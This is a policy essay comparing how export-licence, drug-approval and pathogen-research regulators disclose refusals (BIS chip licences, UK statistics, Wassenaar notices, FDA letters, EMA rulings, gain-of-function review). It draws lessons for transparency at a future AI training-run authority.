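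Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports from Nvidia's accounts that customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8% of the company's revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026. H200 chips sent directly to Chinese buyers earned less than $1 billion, under 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Most of the $7.9 billion must therefore have come from other products or from sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The accounts help investors judge how much Nvidia depends on Chinese customers, but they do not show which of those customers obtained licences or how many BIS refused.

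In September and November, The New York Times went further and checked individual companies, some of whose names it had learned from documents and people familiar with the approvals. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reprints the November investigation. One approved company, New Matrix, was 17 months old and listed an unfinished, empty space in a Beijing industrial park as its address. Two of its main owners appeared in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the US government had put on the Entity List in 2024. Another approved company, Maginfra, had a small locked office that looked deserted. Analysts believed the company was an offshoot of Inspur, which is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military. BIS had apparently approved both companies to assemble the chips into servers for other customers.

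The discrepancy is a good reason to ask how BIS checked these companies. An empty office does not prove that a company is a front, however, and BIS may have had information that the reporters lacked. Outsiders could raise the question only because someone had leaked the names, since they could not have found the industrial park from a published total of ten approvals.

The process inside BIS is even harder to check. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc notes that her own outlet had not verified the report.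 Any such objections would be in the closed files. The immediate stakes were smaller by then because, two days before the report, Nvidia had told investors that it had stopped selling licensed chips in the H200's family to China.

The secrecy probably hid less from the Chinese government than from the American public. Chinese companies need their government's consent to buy the chips, so Chinese officials could ask each company whether it had an American licence. But they would not learn what American officials had said about the company, which may be the more sensitive part of the file.

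### What Congress can see

Section 1761(h) does not allow the government to withhold licensing information from Congress or its auditor, the GAO. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with "appropriate jurisdiction" may request any licence file. The committee may disclose confidential material only if the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. Kessler told the House in July that his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. A legislator with this list could count the failed applications, but would need a committee vote to publish the figures or show the names to an outside expert on Chinese company records.

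Since August 2025, some of this reporting has been automatic. The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires an annual report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with the first one due by 19 August 2026. For each application, the report must give:

- the applicant's name;
- a short description of the item, with its control code and the reason for the control;
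- the end user's name and location;
- an estimated value;
- the decision;
- the date of submission.

The report must also describe any checks on how buyers used the goods and include aggregate statistics. Only the statistics are exempt from the confidentiality rule, and the act does not require anyone to publish them.

The law firm Akin points out in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* that committees could already request all this information. Annual reporting still matters because a committee can't request files on companies it doesn't know about. Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) describes the act as a response to congressional concern about BIS's openness, particularly over licences for restricted organisations in China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes.

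Yet the act would miss the cases that caused the most concern in 2026. It covers only buyers that are both in a country under an arms embargo and on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users. The New York Times described New Matrix and Maginfra as companies with ties to listed firms, so they were apparently not on either list themselves. A listed company could stay out of the report by having a new, unlisted company apply. The act also doesn't require the report to include the date of a decision or the reasons for it. Legislators could see that BIS had approved one listed buyer and refused another, but not why, or whether one had waited a year for an answer.

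Legislators outside the two committees are less well placed to see licence files. On 12 November 2026 Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the Senate Committee on Finance and House Committee on Ways and Means (2026), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to open an investigation of the H200 approvals. They relied on newspaper reports to identify the companies that had received approval, and asked Lutnick to preserve the department's records. They may not have seen the licence files, or may have seen them but been unable to quote them. Their committees deal with taxes and tariffs, so the department could also dispute whether they have "appropriate jurisdiction" over export licences. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval* reports that Wyden and Neal cannot compel testimony until January, when their party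 takes control of Congress.

The letter asks whether Nvidia and its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, influenced the decision to allow H200 sales by directing at least $26 million towards Trump's priorities. Nvidia says its support for the United States is independent of any business interests. Even a complete public register of licences would not settle this question, since Trump made the decision before BIS approved any H200 sales. A register could show whether BIS had treated AMD's applications as favourably as Nvidia's, but it would have to include refusals, as the data did in the study of tariff exclusions and donations.

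### British statistics without names

The British government has published annual reports on export licences since 1997 and quarterly ones since 2004, according to its *Reports and Statistics Home*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) covers both military and dual-use goods. In 2025 the government issued 10,416 standard licences, refused 501 and revoked four. A standard licence generally lets one exporter ship up to a stated quantity of specified goods to a specified recipient.

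The public can see the outcome, the type of licence, the destination, the control code of the goods, their value and how long the government took. In 2025, the government issued 622 licences for permanent exports to China and 1,089 for equipment and software with an information security function. Registered users can filter the data by destination or control code with an online tool. According to the UK government's *Strategic export controls licensing data*, the annual report covers appeals and counts how often officials cited each licensing criterion when they refused a licence. The criteria include human rights, regional stability and the risk that a buyer will pass the goods on. The government sometimes publishes more on a contested destination. The UK government's *Israel export control licensing data* shows that 168 standard licences for military goods and 171 for non-military goods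 were in force for Israel at the end of February 2026.

An outsider can use these figures to detect a change of policy. Refusals averaged 304 a year from 2008 to 2024 but have reached at least 500 in each year since 2023. The department attributes this mainly to its decision in 2022 to extend its controls on military end use to China. A researcher could compare refusal rates for the same goods across destinations and ask why one country was refused more often than another. But the statistics leave out the names of the exporter and the buyer, so nobody could use them to test whether party donors got more licences. Members of Parliament see the same statistics and can question ministers about individual cases. The Chinese government can see that Britain has become stricter and for which kinds of goods, and its own companies can tell it which orders failed.

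Licence values are much less reliable than the number issued. The total value of standard licences fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, though the government issued nearly as many licences. Exporters declare the values themselves, and some ask for far more than they expect to ship so that they won't exceed the limit. Applicants for a training run would have the same motive to overstate the FLOP they need, so a register that listed only the requested amount could exaggerate how much computing the authority had allowed.

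The published statistics also don't show how many applications were withdrawn. In the first quarter of 2026 the government made 2,705 decisions on standard licences, but the department's tables on processing times imply that it closed about 3,750 applications. The other thousand or so include applications that officials stopped, that exporters withdrew or that turned out not to need a licence, and the tables do not separate these groups. The statistics record 110 refusals. If exporters had withdrawn another 110 applications because officials warned them of a refusal, the number of unsuccessful applications would be double the published figure. An AI authority could similarly keep its published refusal rate low by advising weak applicants to withdraw.

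Publication also lets readers find clerical mistakes. One of the tables gives 1,174 as the number of applications for permanent exports that the government completed within 20 working days, but the total for all licence types implies that the figure should be 1,774.

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods requires a similar report. Each year the European Commission collects figures from the member states and publishes the number and value of authorisations by type of item and destination, along with information on refusals. For surveillance technology, the regulation requires more detail, including the number of applications for each item and the decisions on them. Because national governments decide on the licences, outsiders can compare how member states treat similar exports, which they cannot do with the British figures. However, the Commission must protect commercially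 sensitive and national security information, and outsiders cannot trace a decision to a particular company. Members of the European Parliament receive the same report, and governments outside the EU can read it too.

### Refusals shared between governments

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, solves a problem that no single country's register can. If Germany refuses to sell a sensitive machine tool to a buyer, the buyer may ask a Japanese manufacturer for the same thing. Members therefore notify one another of refusals. For ordinary dual-use goods they send totals twice a year. For goods on a shorter list of sensitive items they report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Such a notice gives:

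- the country that refused the licence;
- the item, its control code and the quantity;
- the names and addresses of the intended recipient and any intermediaries;
- the stated use;
- the reason for the refusal.

The notice does not oblige other members to refuse. If Japan approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the German refusal, it should notify the other members. The German government can then ask why Japan reached a different decision. None of the other systems comes closer to an automatic comparison of similar cases, but the approving state decides whether the two sales are essentially identical. Members also don't have to report every approval individually, so they could not calculate whether one of them favoured its own exporters. The American limits on AI chips are mostly outside this exchange, because the United States imposed them on its own and the Wassenaar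 lists do not include them.

Members treat the notices as confidential diplomatic communications and don't share them with outsiders. The US law that keeps the notices from the public also lets congressional committees request the government's copies. In other countries, legislators' access depends on their own governments. A rival government can read the notices if it belongs to the arrangement, as Russia does but China does not.

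There are good reasons for this secrecy. A notice in effect labels a named buyer as dangerous, often based on intelligence, and the buyer could respond by changing its name or intermediary. Publishing a refusal would also alert every supplier outside the arrangement to a customer with money to spend and an unfilled order.

A similar exchange would be useful for AI workloads if several national authorities, rather than one international body, approved training runs. A company that Brazil had refused might otherwise take the same run to India. The authorities would have to agree on when two runs are essentially identical, which is harder for training code than for machine tools. A confidential notice could describe a dangerous method precisely enough for that comparison, but it would also alert every government that received it to the method.

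### Whether names give away customers

| Information | US report to two committees | British public statistics | Wassenaar notice on sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Named | Omitted | Omitted |
| Buyer | Name and location | Country only | Name and address |
| Goods | Description and code | Code | Description and code |
| Amount | Estimated value | Value declared by exporter | Quantity |
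| Outcome | Each decision | Counts of grants, refusals and revocations | Refusals, and approvals that contradict them |
| Reasons | Not required | Counts of criteria cited | Given |
| Timing | Date of submission | Quarter and processing time | Within 60 days of refusal |

The main commercial objection to publication is that a name reveals a customer relationship. In a case under an earlier export law, which Justia reproduces, the Commerce Department refused to identify licence holders. It argued that their names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts, and that it had promised the applicants confidentiality. The first argument is plausible, because a competitor that knew a Chinese laboratory had just bought an American instrument could offer the laboratory the next one at a lower price. But it is a prediction, and the department did not need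 to show that any exporter had lost business this way.

Britain has published export licence refusals, destinations and types of goods for decades without naming companies. There seems to be no documented case of a British exporter losing a customer because of these statistics. This is good evidence against keeping outcomes secret, but weak evidence about the harm from naming companies, which Britain has avoided doing.

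The leaks about the H200 are a better test, though a small one. Journalists named at least eight companies with American approval to buy or handle advanced chips. The reported consequences were embarrassment and a congressional investigation, and there was no sign that a competitor had used the names to take an order from Nvidia. But Nvidia was selling very few H200s to China, and it was already well known in the industry that Alibaba and ByteDance wanted AI chips. A less prominent buyer of an unusual product might have had more to lose.

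Applicants' anonymity in Britain also depends on there being thousands of decisions a year. A competitor can't identify one company among 1,089 licences for information security products, but a single licence for an unusual chip could reveal its only manufacturer. Leaving Nvidia's name out of a table of H200 licences would hide nothing, since no other company makes the chip. An AI authority with thirty applicants would have the same problem. It could still withhold the names of the applicants' customers, which would protect those relationships better than hiding the name of a well-known developer. But that would also hide companies like New Matrix, which attracted suspicion only after reporters learned its name.

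## Drug regulators and the publication of refusal letters

For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, explained its refusals to applicants but told the public nothing, much as BIS does with export licences. Applicants could publish the reasons themselves, and researchers have measured how often they did. Since July 2025 the FDA has published many of its refusal letters, despite objections that the reasons in them reveal applicants' secrets.

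### The complete response letter

If the FDA finishes its review and cannot approve a drug as submitted, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter describes the deficiencies that reviewers found and may recommend ways to correct them, according to *Complete Response Letters*, the introduction to the FDA's public database. For instance, a trial may have failed to show that the drug works, or the factory may have had quality problems. The refusal is often temporary, because the company can fix the problem and apply again.

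The letters were confidential largely because FDA regulations treat even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential. A competitor that knows about an application can guess when the drug might go on sale, and one that reads the refusal can avoid the same mistake. Two lawyers, Karst and Torrente (2015), defend the rule in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* as a basic tenet of drug development, and point out that companies already monitor public listings of one another's studies for competitive purposes.

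An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish refusal letters as it sent them, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Companies had objected that the letters contained business secrets. In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner quotes Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, who wrote that the problem was the number of staff needed to redact the letters, and never industry's objections. An AI authority that refused a few dozen applications a year would have much less redacting to do.

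### What companies told the public

FDA employees could read the confidential letters and compare them with what companies announced. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) examined all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements and checked whether the company's press release covered the same points.

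| Content of the FDA's letters | Number | Disclosed in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

In 24 of the 61 cases, the company's press releases gave the public none of the FDA's reasons. The company issued no press release for 11 letters (18%), and in the other 13 cases the release matched nothing in the letter. Companies were most open about the need for a new trial. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggests this may be because it lets them say they have a clear path forward.

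Karst and Torrente object that the study did not separate important reasons from minor ones or report how many of the companies had to make disclosures to investors. The first objection has some merit, because the average letter contained 11 statements and a short announcement could reasonably leave most of them out. However, the study counted even a vague mention of the same issue as disclosure. Six companies also left higher mortality among treated patients out of their press releases, and that cannot be a minor detail. Because the letters stayed confidential, readers of the study could not find out which drugs these were.

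Companies disclosed even less about applications that the FDA declined to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied 103 of these refusals in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. The applicants disclosed the existence of only 16 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal. Most of the reasons were scientific rather than a matter of missing paperwork.

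An AI developer would have a similar motive to describe a refusal on safety grounds as a request for more information. If only applicants could publish refusals, outsiders would get selective, flattering accounts and could not use them to compare the authority's decisions. The authority also could not answer a company that falsely accused it of bias. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said it drives the agency's staff "crazy" when press releases don't match the letters, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*.

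### The releases since July 2025

The FDA published more than 200 refusal letters on 10 July 2025, all for applications that it had received between 2020 and 2024 and later approved. Eglovitch (2025) points out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that most of the letters had already appeared in the drugs' approval files, and that the new database mainly made them easier to find.

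The second release, in September 2025, went further by including 89 letters from 2024 and 2025 on applications that were still pending or that the company had withdrawn. FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly. It removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but keeps company names. By April 2026 the database held more than 300 letters.

That month an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA through the law firm Covington & Burling. The company called the practice unlawful and complained that the FDA had exposed applications that companies had never announced. According to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*, it wants the FDA to warn a company before publishing, allow it ten days to object, and explain in writing if the agency overrules the objection. Capricor Therapeutics, whose letter was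 in the September batch, had already complained that it received no warning and that the agency had misread its data. Advance notice would address the lack of warning and let companies dispute the agency's reading of their data before publication, and a ten-day delay would do the public very little harm.

The FDA stopped posting new refusal letters in April but did not confirm the pause until July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. A few days later it posted 14 more. One, to the Chinese company Jiangsu Hengrui and its partner Elevar, was a day old, while another was 11 weeks old. The FDA's Transparency Roadmap of 2 October still listed openness about the letters among its aims, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026). But on 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial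 speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

The legal position is also unsettled. Jungman considers publishing some letters "just not legal", because it reveals applications that FDA regulations presume to be confidential. The agency planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would end this presumption, though RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, warns that agencies often miss such dates. Marty Makary, the commissioner who began the releases, also asked Congress for explicit authority before he left in May. But the consumer advocacy group CSPI (2026), which recommends 32 steps towards openness at the FDA, including release of the letters, concludes that none definitely requires a change in statute, though half would benefit from one.

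Evidence that publication has changed companies' behaviour is still mostly anecdotal. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that the biotechnology company Disc published its refusal letter in February 2026, when it announced that the FDA had refused its drug bitopertin. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told BioSpace that investors had unanimously welcomed the policy. Researchers could now repeat the 2015 comparison using the published letters to find out whether companies' announcements have become more complete.

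The letters are more useful than a list of outcomes for detecting favouritism, because readers can compare the evidence the FDA rejected with the evidence it accepted in its approval files. Bitopertin, for example, had received a voucher for a faster review under a controversial programme of Makary's. The published refusal shows that a voucher did not guarantee approval, though one case can't show whether approval was generally easier to get with a voucher. The pauses in publication weaken such comparisons, because outsiders can't be sure that the letters they see are typical as long as the FDA can stop and restart publication without a fixed schedule.

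### Refusals and withdrawals in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. The EU's 2004 regulation on medicines requires the agency to publish information about every refusal, including the reasons. The agency's assessment reports summarise the trials and explain how its experts weighed the benefits against the risks.

The regulation also covers companies that withdraw before a decision. The EMA must publish the company's reasons for withdrawing and its own assessment report, if it has one, after removing confidential commercial information. An applicant that expects a refusal therefore cannot keep the experts' criticisms secret by withdrawing at the last moment. Britain's export statistics, by comparison, would not count a withdrawn application as a refusal. A company that withdraws very early can still avoid a published assessment, because the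 EMA may not have written one yet.

Drug companies have continued to apply for approval in Europe under these rules, which suggests they can tolerate the publication of refusals, but the European market is also too large for most of them to give up. An AI developer might be able to move its training run to a country outside the agreement, so the comparison would be closer if the authority controlled most of the world's advanced chips.

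### The legal test for confidentiality

A regulator that publishes an assessment must still decide what the company can have removed from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question on 22 January 2020 in two cases about requests for documents held by the EMA. *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* concerned a clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency had agreed to remove some details, such as batch numbers and discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, but PTC wanted the whole report withheld. *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA* concerned toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

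The companies argued that such reports should be presumed confidential as a whole. Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the court, agreed, but the judges did not. They held that the EMA may examine each document individually. A company that objects must explain how releasing particular material would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. Even if the company shows this, the agency must release the material if there is an overriding public interest in doing so.

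PTC lost because it made a general claim about the whole report without showing which passages would help a competitor and how. An AI authority could use the same test to stop applicants from labelling entire files as trade secrets. The authority would have to judge the claims itself, and it could record which ones it accepted so that auditors could check whether it had favoured some applicants.

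The rulings are a less reliable guide to cases about refused drugs, because the European Commission, which decides on authorisation after the EMA's assessment, had already approved both products. European law also stops competitors, for several years, from relying on a company's trial data in their own applications, so PTC kept some protection after disclosure. A company whose drug has been refused may have more to lose from disclosure, since a competitor could correct the flaw and reach the market first.

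Companies can keep information out of a freedom of information release more easily under American law than under European law. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company does not have to show substantial competitive harm. Normally keeping the information private is enough, at least where the government has promised confidentiality. An AI developer could say it does this with nearly everything in its application, so an authority using the American test could publish far less than one using the European test.

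### Separating the reason from the data

Both the FDA's redactions and the European reports depend on a distinction between the reason for a refusal and the protected data behind it. Applied to AI, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Drug application | Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Efficacy not shown | Expected capability above the limit | Publish |
| Main finding | The trial missed its target | Small test runs predict a score above the limit | Publish unless the applicant shows specific harm |
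| Advice on reapplying | Run a longer trial | Reduce the run or pause it for tests | Publish in general terms |
| Underlying material | Patient records, manufacturing process | Code, training data, method | Withhold |

The boundary is less clear in practice than in the table. The petition to the FDA complains that the letter to Immedica Pharma gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval, which the letter could do without reproducing the company's data. The advice on reapplying is probably the most sensitive part, because competitors can learn from it what to do as well as what went wrong. The FDA wants to change its regulations so that it can disclose "information on deficiencies in safety and efficacy data", according to BioSpace, but has not made clear how detailed this information would be.

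Drug companies have some protection even if a refusal letter reveals too much. A competitor that learns why a trial failed must still make the drug and test it on patients, which takes years, and patents may prevent it from copying the product. An authority could also publish its reasons for some AI refusals without helping anyone else train a model, for example if it refused a run because the developer had poor security or a dataset containing stolen medical records.

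The distinction fails if the method is short enough to state in a sentence. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, the reasoning model mentioned earlier. Much of the method is having a model attempt mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarding the attempts that succeed. If an authority had refused DeepSeek's application before anyone had published this idea, because the method would raise the model's capability too quickly, a full explanation of the refusal would have included the method. A competitor with enough chips could then have begun testing it within days.

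Under the European test, the company could easily have kept that explanation confidential, since it could point to the exact sentence and describe how competitors would use it. The authority could still have published a broader ground, such as "unapproved training method". But if it had then allowed another company to use a similar method, outsiders could not have seen the inconsistency. They would have had to rely on auditors with access to both files, at least until someone else published the method and so removed the commercial reason for secrecy. If the method was also dangerous, the authority would have to keep the explanation confidential even then.

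## Dangerous pathogen research: explaining a review without spreading the hazard

A full explanation of why an experiment is too risky may help someone repeat it. US health officials have faced this problem with research on dangerous viruses. In 2011 and 2012 they argued over whether journals should print the methods of two completed bird flu studies. Since 2017 they have reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding them, and for years they kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret along with the hazardous details.

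### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were waiting to publish papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin his to Nature. Both papers described laboratory-modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers consider the best animal model for human flu.

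In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out key details. It feared that someone could use them to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. MDedge reported that the board was worried about the methods sections. By then, anyone who followed the news knew that two laboratories had made such viruses and that experts took the danger seriously. Withholding the methods could still have been worthwhile, since a laboratory that knows something is possible must still work out how to do it.

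But some people had good reasons to want the methods. For example, a laboratory that monitors bird flu in poultry might use them to recognise a dangerous change in a natural virus. Somebody would have had to choose which laboratories in which countries qualified, and every additional recipient could have leaked the details. A list limited to American laboratories would have been safer but of little use to a country with an outbreak. The decision was also not an international one. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that an assistant director-general of the World Health Organization declined to comment on the board's later advice because it was addressed to US officials who had not yet responded.

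Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision. According to NIH's *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012), the board had considered clarifications in the manuscripts, the views of additional influenza experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information.

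Outsiders could not check whether this evidence justified the reversal, because some of it was unpublished or sensitive. But before the methods were published, the board disclosed that a third of its voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper and that it had received new information since December. An AI authority could similarly report that its experts split 12 to 6 over a training run, and what kinds of evidence they considered, without describing the run.

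### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* cites a newspaper report that Henk Bleker, the secretary for foreign trade, thought the government could prevent publication of the virus "recipe" by denying a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier vowed never to apply for a permit to publish a scientific paper because he did not want to set a precedent. He later applied under protest. If he had not, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

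The government granted the licence in April 2012, and Erasmus went to court to overturn the licence requirement. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would therefore need permits too. An appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015. According to slides on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the appeal judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had received its licence. The Dutch government considered itself vindicated, but the courts had not settled whether it could require a licence.

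An AI company could be in the same position. If it received approval after months of unreasonable demands, it might have no decision to appeal, and later applicants would face the same demands. A company that was refused could go to court, but the judges might have to keep the central evidence out of their published ruling.

Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of Dual-Use Research Under the Export Authorisation Process*, asks whether trade controls are an appropriate way to control scientific publication. One difficulty is that officials can limit an ordinary export licence to a named buyer, but they can't choose who reads a published journal article.

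### Four cases in seven years

The US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are agents that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death in many people. NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, screened the proposals it wanted to fund and referred the relevant ones to an HHS review group.

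By 2024 the group had reviewed only four projects. ASPR, the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies, coordinates the reviews and lists all four projects in *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. The group accepted two projects referred in 2018, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It found the relevant parts of two others, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable. NIAID funded the rest of the 2019 project but no part of the 2024 one.

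The outcomes for these four projects can be counted in two ways. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) describes three as modified or cut to make them acceptable and one as not funded, so by that count three quarters passed review. But the reviewers had rejected the dangerous part of the 2019 project, so it could also be counted as a refusal, which would mean that half failed. An AI register would need a rule for counting partial refusals, such as permission to train a model without the biological data the applicant wanted to include.

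The list also leaves out proposals that never reached the review group. NIAID's screening committee could let researchers choose to go to departmental review, change or remove the risky work, or submit a new proposal. Proposals from researchers who removed the work are not among the four listed. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by a related policy on research that others could misuse. Most of them probably fell far below the threshold for departmental review, but outsiders cannot tell how many did.

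### How the 2018 approvals became public

HHS did not announce the two approvals. *Science* reported them in early 2019, and they involved the same Wisconsin and Rotterdam laboratories as the 2011 papers. In a *Washington Post* opinion piece that February, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued that the public must be kept informed of such experiments. Lipsitch worried that the work could cause an accidental pandemic, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*.

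In *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research*, Inglesby asked officials to disclose the review committee's composition and skills, its decision criteria, and each project's specific risks, benefits and risk assessment before the government paid for it.

UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments* recounts that HHS and NIH responded by publicising the two projects but not the risk reviews. The reviewers also remained anonymous. The Federalist, a conservative magazine, reported in *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open, chair says* (2022) that HHS had given House Republicans some of the names, but in confidence because of concerns about the reviewers' personal security. It also reported that Anthony Fauci, then the director of NIAID, had declined to say how many grants there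 were for gain-of-function research (which gives an organism new or enhanced traits), saying the number would depend on how the work was defined in a given year.

Personal security is a serious reason to withhold reviewers' names, since this research attracts a lot of anger, but it doesn't justify hiding their fields of expertise or whether any of them had a conflict of interest. Fauci was right that the count depends on the definition, but NIH could have published both.

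In February 2022 the government asked the biosecurity board to evaluate the framework (NSABB, 2023). The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reported in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the board recommended more transparency to build public trust. At the time, apart from those involved in the process, only the board and a few members of Congress knew who the reviewers were. The board also found that NIH referred few projects for closer scrutiny.

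In 2023, GAO similarly recommended that HHS publish information on the reviewers' makeup and expertise, and on how they applied their criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not acted on this by December 2025.

Other American bodies publish more about hazardous biology. The Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins, publishes how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied each year. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions it funds for certain genetic research to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, and NIH itself publishes the committees' membership lists. Publishing these lists shows that NIH doesn't regard reviewers' names as hazardous in themselves, though members of these local committees may be at less risk than members of a national group, which would attract more attention.

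Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO that they supported publishing totals, including the number of projects refused because of risk. The FDA said it did not publish such information because nobody required it to.

### The new policy of 2026

A revised policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, 2025). His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for a public source of information on the research programmes and awards covered. This was to include, where the law allowed, work the government had stopped or suspended, as long as publication did not compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property.

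The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. Agencies may fund research that comes close to this definition only after a new independent body has reviewed it. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026.

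The policy requires less public reporting than the order. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but the policy does not provide for a public list of awards. It also adds to the order's exceptions, with new ones for the safety and security of research, confidential business information and sensitive information about individuals. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* nevertheless describes the transparency measures as strong.

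A report on the review body's recommendations could miss important decisions. The funding agency has the final say, so readers might not learn that it had ignored the body's advice. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals need review. The body may audit up to 25% of the statements that no review is needed, but it does not have to publish the results. Institutions must tell their main federal funder about relevant privately funded research they carry out, and the funder treats the information as proprietary where appropriate.

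### What reviewers can explain safely

Much of what HHS withheld would not have helped anyone make a dangerous virus. The table below compares practice under the 2017 framework with the 2026 policy.

| Part of the record | Practice from 2017 | Policy of 2026 | Hazard if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' names | Secret; some given to Congress in confidence | Body must provide them; recipient unspecified | None technical, but a personal risk |
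| Conflicts of interest | Outsiders could not check | Body must confirm there are none | None |
| Criteria | Published, with little on how reviewers applied them | Definitions published; body writes its own criteria | Low if they stay general |
| Timing | Year of referral | Target of 90 days; no duty to publish dates | Little or none |
| Outcome | Published for four projects | Annual report on recommendations | Depends on the description |
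| Risk assessment | Withheld | Goes to the agency and the review body | Varies from page to page |
| Methods | Withheld for refused work | No duty to publish | High |

Inglesby's request for risk assessments is the hardest to meet. An assessment may describe staff training and emergency plans, which people living near the laboratory have good reason to read. It may also explain what a modified virus could do and which changes would give it those abilities. Officials could publish the material on training and emergency plans, but they would have to summarize the material on the virus so generally that outsiders could hardly judge whether the reviewers were right.

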